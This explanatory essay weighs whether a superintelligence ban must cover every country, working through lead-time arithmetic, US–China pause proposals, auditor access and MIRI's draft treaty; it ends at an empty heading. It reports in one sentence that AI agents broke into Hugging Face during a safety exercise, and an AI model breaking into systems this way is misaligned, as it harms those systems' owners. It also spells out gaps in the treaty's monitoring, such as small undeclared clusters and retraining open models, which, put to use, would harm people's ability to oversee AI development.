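# Whether a ban on superintelligence must be enforced everywhere, and what joint research inside a treaty zone changes

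## The claim and the terms it uses

Superintelligence, also called artificial superintelligence (ASI), is AI that would be substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, though several leading AI companies openly aim to. In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence made with anything like present methods would kill every human being, and they want governments to ban its development worldwide for a long time.

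One common reply is that governments could instead build superintelligence together, in a single international project that has no rivals and can take as long as it needs. On the book's website, in *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that such a collaboration "still requires an international ban everywhere else", because without one the collaborators would not have enough time. They would reject the collaboration even with the ban in place, since they think nobody yet has the technical ability to build superintelligence safely.

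The point about time doesn't depend on that rejection. Someone can favor a joint project and still accept that it must be accompanied by a ban. How far the ban must extend then depends on how fast outsiders could develop superintelligence and how long the careful work would take. Here, a ban is a legal prohibition on developing superintelligence and on the training or research that leads to it. The states that join the agreement are its parties, and their territories make up the treaty zone.

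### What it takes to build an advanced model

Engineers train modern AI models rather than writing them line by line. In a training run, computers adjust billions or even trillions of numbers inside the model until it performs well. The size of a run is usually measured by counting floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic, and the total is the model's training compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft agreement with commentary from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, gives a figure of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025.

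Arithmetic on that scale takes specialised chips. The usual yardstick is Nvidia's H100, which performs 990 trillion operations a second according to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an example treaty on the book's website. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed, sixteen would need eight years to train DeepSeek-R1, and sixteen thousand would need three days. Real clusters run well below full speed, so both would take longer, but the ratio holds. A country with few chips could therefore still train such a model, but slowly.

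Governments can also withhold chips. In a November 2025 post about states that stay outside an agreement, MIRI's governance team points out that American companies design most AI chips, TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all of the processors, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, makes the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require.

Methods are harder to withhold. Researchers keep finding ways to reach a given capability with less compute, and this algorithmic progress helps anyone who learns the methods. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate that the compute needed falls threefold each year. If research continued freely, a cap on the size of training runs would therefore limit capabilities less each year.

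Nobody knows how much compute or cleverness superintelligence would take, and people disagree about where it starts. Malo Bourgon, who runs MIRI, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that he does not think there is one standard definition. His own is roughly an AI that is better at every cognitive task than any human, and probably than all humans combined. The example treaty at If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies instead counts an AI as superintelligent if it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The treaty's threshold is more useful for deciding who must stop, and "the dangerous level" below refers to it.

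### Three meanings of "everywhere"

A ban everywhere might mean that every state has signed it. It might mean that somebody enforces it in every territory. Or it might mean that no project anywhere is able to succeed. People slide between these, and they come apart easily. Suppose that every country but one has signed and keeps its word, and consider what the last one might do:

- It signs too, then looks away while a company fills a warehouse with smuggled chips. Every state has signed, but the ban goes unenforced in one territory and a project there may succeed.
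- It refuses to sign, but it outlaws the work on its own account and its police raid every laboratory they hear of. Five people with a much cheaper method escape notice. Enforcement reaches every territory, yet one signature is missing and a project may succeed.
- It refuses to sign and passes no such law, but it has no advanced chips and no researchers who would know what to do with them. No project can succeed, although one state has neither signed nor enforced anything.

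MIRI's texts make sense only if these meanings are kept apart. Scher and colleagues write that a halt "must extend to all countries", but soon afterwards they write that a determined coalition led by the United States and China would probably be enough, because it could bring other developers in or suppress their work. In its post on outside states, MIRI likewise holds that an agreement can work without worldwide adoption, but that one incautious project outside it could cancel the sacrifices of every party. Both pairs of statements are consistent if a ban must cover every project but need not be signed by every state. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to hold the same view. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* they allow that some states might refuse, and they accept that the signatories may then have to use force.

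Read charitably, the claim is that every project outside the collaboration must be unable to succeed. Signatures and inspections are ways of bringing that about. This requirement is hard to verify, because a government can count signatures but can't directly observe that nobody, anywhere, is close to succeeding.

The claimants think a single success matters so much because the harm would spread beyond the country that made the mistake. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft agreement, if anyone anywhere builds a superhuman AI with present methods, the most likely result is catastrophe. Scher and colleagues describe two routes to extinction, both of which would include the countries that held back. The AI might kill people deliberately, for instance to stop them from making a competitor, or people might die as a side effect of whatever else it was pursuing.

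Coverage, meaning the share of the world's relevant chips, researchers and projects that the ban actually constrains, is therefore a poor measure on its own. A ban that covers 80% of the chips may work if the rest are scattered in lots too small to use, but one that covers 99% fails if the remaining 1% is enough for one project. Someone who expects the builder to keep control of the machine will also worry about a foreign success, but because of the power it would give the builder, and may be more willing to run the risk.

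### The lead-time condition

The argument about time comes down to a comparison between two numbers of years. Let g be how many years the nearest outsider trails the point where the parties stopped. Let d be the years of work, at the pace of the leading developers before the halt, from that point to the dangerous level. Let r be the outsider's speed as a fraction of that pace. The outsider has g + d years of frontier-pace work ahead of it, so the lead time L, the years before it arrives, is

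L = (g + d) / r

The ban works only if L exceeds S, the number of years that safe work takes. Safe work is the research that must be done before anyone could build superintelligence without losing control of it.

If g = 0.5 and d = 1, an outsider working at full frontier pace (r = 1) arrives in 1.5 years. These values are only illustrative, though a g of half a year is about what Scher and colleagues give for the lead of the United States over the nearest Chinese company. Held to a tenth of the frontier pace, the outsider takes 15 years, and held to a twentieth, 30. If safe work needs S = 20 years, only the twentieth is slow enough. In general, r has to stay below (g + d)/S, which here is 7.5%.

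The "nearest" project is the one that would arrive first, which is not necessarily the one with the smallest lag. An outsider two years behind that works at half the frontier pace arrives in six years, while one six months behind that works at a tenth of the pace takes 15. The nearest project might also be inside the treaty zone. A covert project in a party state starts with g = 0, so at a tenth of the frontier pace it would need 10 years, compared with 15 for the foreign project at the same pace.

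The weak spot of the formula is that it treats r as fixed. A halt may lower r at first. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower six months behind a leader, with 81% of the follower's initial progress coming from diffusion, meaning the spread of what the leader has already worked out. Once the leader stops, there is less and less left to copy as the gap closes, and the follower needs 12 months to make up six. In the simplest version of the model the catch-up time is

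T = ln(1 + u) / δ

where δ is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month and u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment of the halt. The more a follower has lived off the leader, the longer it takes to catch up relative to its original lag.

Growing compute, by contrast, shortens the time a follower needs to catch up. Gan assumes that computing capacity doubles every six months even while both sides pause. A follower that starts to cheat one year into the pause catches up in 8.6 months, and one that waits two years needs only 5.7 months. These figures cover only the distance g, up to the frozen frontier. Beyond it, the follower has nobody to copy and must cover the remaining distance d by itself. Gan states that the figures are illustrative. They also assume that the follower's stock of chips keeps growing, which a working chip embargo would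 prevent.

Even slow growth in r can greatly shorten the time before an outsider arrives. At a constant twentieth of frontier pace, the outsider in the earlier example takes 30 years. If its speed doubles every five years through better methods or smuggled hardware, it arrives after about 12 years, before the 20 years of safe work are finished. An agreement that seems to leave ample time when it is signed can therefore fail even if no one breaks it more flagrantly than before.

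Nobody knows d, the time from the current frontier to superintelligence, and Scher and colleagues say outright that it is unclear. If an outsider is six months behind and works at a tenth of frontier pace, the lead time is seven and a half years when d is three months and 55 years when d is five years. Governments would have to choose how strictly to police outsiders without knowing how long the lead time was.

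A breakthrough could make the calculation useless. In *Why a research ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares recall that one paper in 2017 set off the present wave of language models by describing an algorithm that made training practical on commercial chips. They don't know whether AI that can do AI research, and so build smarter successors, is one such discovery away or five. If somebody found a way to train powerful AI on ordinary consumer hardware, r would jump, d would shrink, and control over chips would no longer slow anybody much. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, they say a ban would not hold forever in any case, because researchers would probably find far more efficient methods eventually, or a rogue actor would get round it. L is therefore finite on their account too, and they need it only to be longer than S.

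### How long safe work takes

Yudkowsky and Soares think S is very large. They write that eighty years "might well be enough", and their best plan for that time is to wait for biotechnology to produce much more intelligent human researchers, who might get superintelligence right on the first attempt. Scher and colleagues also describe a halt that could last decades. They think a pause of about five years might cut the risk substantially and still not be enough.

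Others set S far lower. The disagreement is mostly about alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend. If early human-level systems could do most of the alignment research, a short pause might be enough. Scher and colleagues reply that safe systems may be too weak to solve the problem, and stronger ones may not be trustworthy. This seems to me a good reason to doubt automated research, but it doesn't show that S is decades long.

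Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, works with much shorter periods. He envisages about ten years for safety work with strong international cooperation, one to three years if the US government secures a lead, and two to nine months if a leading company has only its own head start. These periods are what different levels of political will might allow, and he does not claim that the work would be finished within them. Still, planning around nine months makes sense only if that much time could be of real use.

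The table keeps g = 0.5 and d = 1 and treats each period as if it were S.

| Period taken as S | Where the figure comes from | Outsiders must stay below |
|---|---|---|
| 80 years | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | 1.9% of frontier pace |
| 20 years | the worked example | 7.5% |
| 10 years | Greenblatt, strong international cooperation | 15% |
| 3 years | Greenblatt, upper end of a lead secured by the US government | 50% |
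| 9 months | Greenblatt, upper end of a company's own lead | no slowing needed |

Keeping every outsider below 2% of frontier pace for eighty years would require something close to the worldwide ban that Yudkowsky and Soares call for, while keeping them to half of frontier pace for three years might require little more than export controls. Better intelligence about foreign laboratories would not settle which of these is needed, because the limit depends too little on the outsider's lag. With S at 20 years, doubling the lag from six months to a year only raises the limit from 7.5% to 10%.

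## A pause agreed by the United States and China alone

The smallest treaty zone under serious discussion consists of the United States and China. Most frontier AI development happens in these two countries, so a pause agreed between them would stop the projects most likely to produce superintelligence while leaving every other country free to continue. It is unclear how long the pause could last before another country caught up.

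In November 2025, Scher and colleagues roughly estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries paused and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the agreement would "fall to the next closest actor, likely in a couple of years". The sentence with both figures has a citation but no calculation. The six months are clearly the time the Chinese company would need to catch up. The couple of years may also be only catch-up time, or may include the further time needed to reach superintelligence.

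### How far behind the others are

Later estimates have supported the six-month figure. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's "AI czar" until May 2026 and still advises President Trump, said in June that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. He was arguing against regulation, and a short lead suited his argument. But a December 2026 ChinaTalk analysis, *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, gives six to seven months while arguing nearly the opposite, that the United States has room to slow down.

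ChinaTalk also estimates that China would be about 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow the American companies so closely. Following saves effort because Chinese companies can train their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation), adopt efficiency gains that others have already proved, buy the same training material more cheaply, and read about promising techniques on blogs. Spies may supply what they can't get in these ways.

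A follower like this slows down when the leader stops, as in Gan's model, so an American pause would probably gain more time than "around six months". But ChinaTalk's optimism doesn't apply to a full halt. The article covers limits on computing power or automated research, which would reduce the American lead, and later release dates, which probably wouldn't reduce it at all. If American companies stopped altogether, any Chinese company that kept making progress would eventually pass them.

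There is much less support for the estimate that a third country is a couple of years behind. *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty*, published in The Dossier, counts two countries at the frontier and calls Mistral, the French company that is Europe's best-known contender, "rather inconsequential". *America First*, an August 2026 essay on whether the United States could slow down alone, assumes that only one country can produce a frontier model. These are impressions, and they are as consistent with a lag of four years as with one of two.

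Test scores comparing the best French or Korean model with the best American one would be a poor guide to what France or Korea could do during a pause. The scores could overstate or understate it.

The score may overstate what the country could do on its own. If a company trained its model on American chips and on the outputs of American models, part of its success depends on supplies that a pause could cut off. Anthropic, the American AI company, considers these two supplies decisive for how close China stays to the frontier. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies and has an interest in saying so, but ChinaTalk also estimates that China's lag would double if it could not follow the leaders. A smaller country with fewer researchers would presumably lose at least as much.

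The score may also understate what the country has to work with. Some companies publish their models as open weights, so anyone can download the numbers that make up a model and run it on their own machines. The Associated Press reported in *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (ABC News, 2026) that China is pursuing worldwide adoption of its cheap open models. A government can forbid further releases, but it can't recall the copies already on private disks in many countries. Each copy is as good as the original, and its owner can train it further for much less than the first training cost.

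On the day a pause begins, a third country can start from the best model it can download, whoever made it. If Chinese companies have published something close to their best work, that model may be well under a year behind the American frontier. A country that has the model is still far from being able to build its successor. In the lead-time condition, open weights therefore shorten the outsider's lag but do little to speed up its research. Suppose again that the dangerous level is one year of frontier-pace work away. A country two years behind, working at a tenth of that pace, needs 30 years to get there. If downloaded weights put it only half a year behind, it needs 15.

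Research outside the two countries could still speed up in some ways. Researchers whose work has become illegal in California or Beijing could take jobs in Paris. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so an American ban would have to cover American companies' work abroad. The chipmaking firms TSMC, in Taiwan, and ASML, in the Netherlands, would also be outside the zone, and the United States would need to use its strong influence over both.

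### What the two governments have agreed

So far the United States and China have agreed to talk. Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026 and decided to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The United States calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, but the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI of any kind, so the name does not mean that the two countries are negotiating about machines that surpass humanity.

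The channel needs a good deal of work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the American state-funded broadcaster, that each government would first need a system at home that requires companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, breaking into computers in either country. That summer, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models had already broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise.

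VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) reported that on November 10 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the next round of talks to exchange methods for evaluating advanced models before release and for preserving human control. He didn't say whether the incident channel was working yet. Six days later the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected.

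Trump and Xi then met for an hour on November 19, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Bessent afterwards told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this agreement, VOA noted. At the same summit, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The two leaders were due to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

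None of this limits what either country may build. For a pause, the governments would have to name the training and research that must stop and then let somebody check that it had stopped. Yet they haven't even published their understanding about military decisions, which would be a much smaller step. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* points out that an earlier understanding, the 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, also wasn't a formal agreement.

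Even if both governments wanted a pause, they would also have to decide who should run it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes several American agencies competing over who evaluates advanced models, while China lacks a body with clear authority to do so. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", as The Straits Times reported. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can bear.

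### The proposals to slow down

Pressure for something stronger came first from inside the companies. On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading American AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which gathered more than 1,300 signatures. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning the use of AI to do the work of AI researchers. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Someone could sign it without thinking that the time to slow down had come. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, take the letter to imply that companies are close to automating their research and that doing so would be dangerous. They favor preparing to slow down but aren't sure that the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks.

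Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, went further in September. He had come to believe that AI was advancing much faster because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he proposed three steps: outside evaluators with permanent access to each company, limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. The third step had four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that he also wanted to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and to stop Chinese companies from copying American models.

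Even so, he does not support a ban. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He would slow development by an amount that keeps the United States ahead, and he treats a full pause as a distant last level.

Sacks answered the September essay with "go ahead". In a post quoted at length in The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*, he wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI could slow down without asking for regulation if they thought their unreleased models were too dangerous. He added that China was very unlikely to join a global agreement. He told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that the Chinese "will race ahead" if America paused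 all development. If the American companies are as far ahead as he says, a voluntary slowdown would slow frontier development for a while. But his two remarks are hard to reconcile, because the shorter the American lead, the sooner Chinese companies would overtake during a voluntary slowdown.

Beijing criticized Amodei's essay rather than treating it as an offer. The Foreign Ministry said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, and Global Times described the essay as a Cold War playbook. The complaint has some merit, since the essay asks China to cooperate on safety while America restricts Chinese access to chips. Still, neither reply rules out talks. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, said the same week that the two countries should expand their dialogue on AI because the need for cooperation was growing.

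The columnist in The New Indian Express uses a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute to make a related criticism. In the model, two players race, and whether they pause depends on the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, how harmful losing control would be, and their uncertainty about whether the prize exists. In one of the four outcomes, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake it. Amodei's remedy is to withhold chips, but in the model the sprint ends when the laggard becomes more afraid of a catastrophe. That would make sharing evidence about dangerous incidents with Beijing more useful than another round of export controls, and the incident channel might then matter more than its modest terms suggest.

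### Whether each could check the other

The same Dossier columnist doubts that any limit on the speed of AI research could be verified. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water left out underground tests because nobody could reliably detect them from a distance. A data centre that is training its own successor looks the same from outside as one that is answering users' questions. The columnist concludes that a deal with China would be "unverifiable by its nature" and would in practice slow only the United States.

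Both objections assume that the inspectors stay outside the companies. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026), by two researchers from the Center for AI Safety, proposes that American and Chinese auditors work inside each other's leading AI companies. The auditors could walk around the offices and data centres and question employees. They could also read, but not alter, internal messages, code, work logs and records of what the chips are doing. Most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes, so much of the evidence exists and would only have to be handed over.

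With that access, the auditors could check whether the jobs that use the most computing power serve forbidden research. They could limit how long AI agents work unsupervised, or measure a model before and after its final stages of training and block it if it had become too capable. Skeptics of a deal worry that a state could falsify the signals from monitoring devices attached to its chips. Choussat and Khoja reply that a person who reads the logs and stands next to the engineers doesn't depend on such devices. They cite as precedent the American and Russian inspectors who counted warheads at each other's bases.

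It would be very hard to hide a training run that occupies thousands of chips from people on the inside who can read the job records and talk to the staff. Inside access works less well for detecting new ideas. Unlike a warhead, which can be counted, a more efficient training method may exist for months only in a few people's heads, and an auditor has to understand it before recognising that it breaks the rules.

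To detect hidden projects at companies outside the inspection, Choussat and Khoja would have the main chip suppliers hand over their production and sales records. Subtracting the chips in declared data centres would show how many are unaccounted for, and satellite images and electricity data would be used to look for them. This should reveal a large hidden project, but it would be less effective against one that needs few chips or obtains them by smuggling.

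The auditors would also carry knowledge home. Choussat and Khoja accept this and argue that the companies' secrets already leak. They are probably right that neither side can keep much from a determined rival. But full access would make it even easier for China to follow American companies, and ChinaTalk's estimate suggests that following already saves China about seven months. This would do the United States little harm during the pause, but if the agreement broke down, the Americans would restart with a smaller lead than they had when they signed. Opponents in Washington would know that in advance. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the government to speed up work on verification technology that would allow agreements between parties who distrust each other. Choussat and Khoja think a pause could start without waiting for that technology.

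So the technical dispute depends on whether the two governments would admit each other's inspectors. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, argues that shared self-interest would be enough without trust. Ro Khanna, a Democratic member of Congress, said in CBS News' *Rep. Ro Khanna says "international agreement" on AI is needed with China* that he wanted Trump to ask Xi for checks on data centres. Neither government has offered anything like this.

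### What happens to everyone else

These proposals barely address a third country that keeps developing AI. The employees call for an "international effort" in their letter, but their central request names no state. Amodei writes of "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI", but he divides them into democracies, which would coordinate, and authoritarian states, of which he singles out China. Sacks came closest to the problem in May, when he warned in Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground* that Chinese models "and other models that other actors could train" would soon have advanced cyber capabilities. He was arguing against strong regulation at home, and he suggested no way to stop those other actors. The Leuven model has only two players, so it cannot represent a third country.

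In November 2025, China's president, Xi Jinping, promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation that would set governance rules and make AI a "public good for the international community", according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. Such a body could one day let other countries take part in negotiations over a pause. But its present purpose is to spread AI, and together with China's open models, it would tend to give anyone outside the agreement a more advanced starting point.

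How much it matters that other countries are left out depends on how much time the pause is meant to provide. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. A third country that is two years behind, with a further year of work to reach the dangerous level, would need three years even at the full pace of today's leaders. A two-power pause could therefore provide that year or two without anyone stopping the outsiders. If downloaded weights cut the lag to half a year, outsiders would need only a year and a half at full pace, and would have to stay below three-quarters of that pace to leave two full years. That is probably achievable, since no third country comes near the American or Chinese effort today.

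During a longer pause, somebody has to slow the outsiders down. Outsiders who start two years behind must stay below 30% of frontier pace over Greenblatt's ten years, and below 4% over the eighty years of Yudkowsky and Soares. If they start only half a year behind, both limits are halved. Their pace would also change over such a long period. If Amodei is right that AI has begun to speed up its own development, a downloadable model with that ability would let a small team abroad do the work of a much larger one.

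The chip count is the part of Choussat and Khoja's scheme that reaches beyond the United States and China. Sales records would show the two governments that a company in France or the Gulf had bought 50,000 chips, but would not give their auditors the right to enter the building where the chips were kept. The governments could refuse to sell the company more chips, but that would not affect the ones already installed. They would need the host country's consent to find out what those chips were being used for.

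## The MIRI draft agreement: a halt for everyone

Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted for MIRI in November 2025, a company in France or the Gulf could keep its 50,000 chips only if its government joined and let inspectors in. The United States and China would still be in charge, but the halt would have no end date and would have to take effect in every country. The draft's fifteen articles and commentary describe in some detail what would happen to a country that refused to join.

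The United States and China would at first be the only members of an Executive Council that acts by consensus, so each would have a veto. Under them, a Coalition Technical Body would track chips, coordinate inspections and decide which research is off limits. Its director-general could tighten a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Other states could join, and the council might invite some of them to its discussions, but they would have no vote. The earlier version at If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies did give them one, through a council of fifteen members, ten of them elected, that took most decisions by majority. Concentrating power in two governments makes the rules quicker to change and probably easier for those governments to accept, but it gives every other country less reason to sign.

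### The limits on training and chips

Parties would ban all training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴, would have been over this limit. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would check that the code used only methods from an approved list. Smaller runs would need no approval. Scher and colleagues would rather limit a model's abilities than its training compute, but nobody can reliably predict those abilities before training.

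A separate limit covers models that already exist. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. Since nobody can stop people from running these models, the draft limits only their further training, to 10²³ FLOP.

To enforce these limits, the parties have to know where the chips are. Any cluster with more computing capacity than sixteen H100s must stand in a declared facility that inspectors can enter. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a well-run training job gets perhaps half of that. Sixteen of them then manage 8 × 10¹⁵ a second, so a run at the limit takes

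10²⁴ ÷ (8 × 10¹⁵) = 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds

or about four years. Scher and colleagues give two years, because they assume that the chips calculate with 8-bit numbers, which doubles the speed. Theirs is the safer figure to plan with, since under their counting rule an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one.

The limit on further training is much easier to break. At the same speed, sixteen chips reach 10²³ FLOP in ten weeks. Someone with half a million dollars could download a strong open model and train it past the limit while owning too few chips to have to declare them.

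Larger clusters are faster, so the authorities would look for them first. The table gives Scher and colleagues' proposed schedule, which assumes 8-bit arithmetic.

| Cluster size in H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Authorities register it by |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | never |

The schedule leaves almost no margin, because the authorities would find each size of cluster at about the time it could have finished a forbidden run. For the smallest clusters, the schedule also conflicts with the draft's Article V, which gives parties 120 days to register everything above the sixteen-chip threshold.

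Intelligence agencies can recognise a site with 100,000 chips, and probably one with 10,000, from its size, heat and power lines. Scher and colleagues are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect those with fewer than 100 to be hard to detect. To find such small sites, investigators would depend on sales records, interviews with technicians, and informers. Many chips are missing from the sales records. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even 100,000 of them, gathered in one place, would finish a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three hours.

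Once the chips are in a monitored building, inspectors have to tell training apart from ordinary use, in which a finished model answers questions. One method is based on the connections between chips. With present algorithms, training needs much faster connections than ordinary use does, so chips on a slow network can run a model but can't practically train a large one. If the inspectors still can't tell, the operator has to switch the chips off. It is harder to detect a finished model doing forbidden research, because the chips run it in the same way as ordinary use. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that existing models couldn't contribute much to such research. If Amodei was right a year later that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, inspectors would also have to check what the models were working on.

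### Effect in every country, signatures from some

Scher and colleagues want the halt to reach all countries, while MIRI's post on outside states accepts that some may not join. These positions are compatible if the halt can take effect in places that haven't signed the treaty. For example, the coalition would need Taiwan's chip factories, but Taiwan's disputed status makes it an awkward signatory to a treaty led by China. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound and admit inspectors, as it already does for its nuclear facilities. The halt would then apply fully in Taiwan even though it hadn't joined the treaty.

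Taiwan would be cooperating, but in a country that refuses the halt, other states would have to impose its effects from outside, and the draft doesn't oblige them to. MIRI's summary explains that signatories don't have to enforce the ban on non-signatories. They only have to help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures by others. The articles encourage but do not require signatories to look for dangerous projects abroad, and allow them to act against such projects. The halt's effect in a holdout, a state that stays outside by choice, would therefore depend on a new decision in Washington or Beijing each time, perhaps about a country that one of them was protecting.

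The two texts also use different standards of success. For Scher and colleagues, a halt is effective if nobody builds superintelligence. In the post, MIRI promises that unsanctioned programmes would progress more slowly and be more likely to be detected, but concedes that a pause without global coverage can't remove the risk entirely. Slower progress is enough only if it meets the lead-time condition. The reconciliation therefore also requires assuming that a country without access to chips would stay below a few percent of frontier pace for decades. MIRI gives no figure for such a country's pace.

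If only some countries join, it matters which ones. MIRI calls it vital to include those with very large numbers of advanced chips, and simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose a country stays out with 50,000 H100s already installed. If they run for three years before wearing out, they can perform nearly 5 × 10²⁷ operations, almost 5,000 times the limit for a single run, even if an embargo begins on the first day.

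### What staying outside would cost

The embargo is a severe penalty for a country with few chips. Parties would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to a non-party, and they would need permission to sell it any other chip made with a 28-nanometre or finer process, including phone and laptop processors. The holdout could hardly make its own AI chips without TSMC and ASML. Scher and colleagues think that only two or three plants can run the process used for most AI chips, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate production of the specialised memory these chips need. China is building its own supply chain, so holdouts would have a second supplier, which could improve every year, unless China joined the embargo. If it did, they would have to rely on the chips they already had, which wear out within a few years.

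The articles don't stop a non-party from renting chips in a party's data centre and using them over the internet, provided that inspectors can see what the chips are doing. Scher and colleagues mention a ban on such rentals, and on outside access to AI models, only as an option for later. One argument against the ban is that a country that can rent has less reason to hoard chips and does its computing where inspectors can watch. But that country also gets many of the benefits of membership without joining.

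The draft restricts researchers much as it restricts chips. Parties may not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish prohibited research, or help anyone else to do it. In its post, MIRI interprets this duty as applying to people abroad, so a researcher who moved to a holdout to continue forbidden work would risk arrest. That threat matters to someone who wants to travel or go home, but much less to someone the host country protects. Scher and colleagues also cite a 1990s programme that paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research, and MIRI proposes similar funded jobs for AI developers. This would be affordable because the leading companies employ perhaps 5,000 researchers between them, of whom only a few hundred may be critical to building the best models. Because that group is so small, a holdout would also gain a lot by recruiting fifty of the right people.

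MIRI also suggests penalising non-parties by banning imports of their AI services, though this proposal is in the post but not the articles. The articles mention sanctions and visa bans, and as a last resort they allow "protective actions", which range from cyber sabotage to air strikes on data centres.

A country that joins gets access to the coalition's supervised computing clusters, and poorer members also get technical help and part of their costs covered. This is a good offer for a state that never meant to build superintelligence. A state that does want to build it gains little from chips it may use only under supervision, so the draft has to rely on denial and threats.

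Leaving the agreement is harder than never having joined. A party that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice and, during that year, hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment while the other parties watch. A government leaving in order to build superintelligence would prefer to keep its chips and leave without notice. Scher and colleagues concede this problem and cite North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. They mention stronger safeguards, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's clusters, but leave them out of the draft.

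### How outsiders can do harm without building superintelligence

A holdout can weaken the agreement even without a project of its own, by hosting someone else's. A party that wanted to cheat could move its forbidden research there, where inspectors can't enter, and the other parties would have trouble proving it. According to MIRI, the opportunity alone would damage trust, because each party would know that its rivals had somewhere to hide a laboratory.

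Holdouts also make membership more expensive. The coalition has to monitor every country outside it, including the harmless ones, and this costs the most at the start, when there are many countries to watch and few members to share the expense. Companies outside would save the expense of complying and could undercut companies inside, which would then lobby their governments to leave or never to join. A coalition with enough money and a large enough market could manage both problems by paying for the monitoring itself and refusing to import the cheaper services.

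Knowledge is much harder to contain. If a company in a holdout country released a model more capable than any available in the treaty zone, people inside the zone would download it, and inspectors would have to deal with a stronger model in ordinary use. The holdout could also publish better methods. Every hidden project, including those inside the zone, could then use them, and no embargo would undo that.

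### When training gets cheaper

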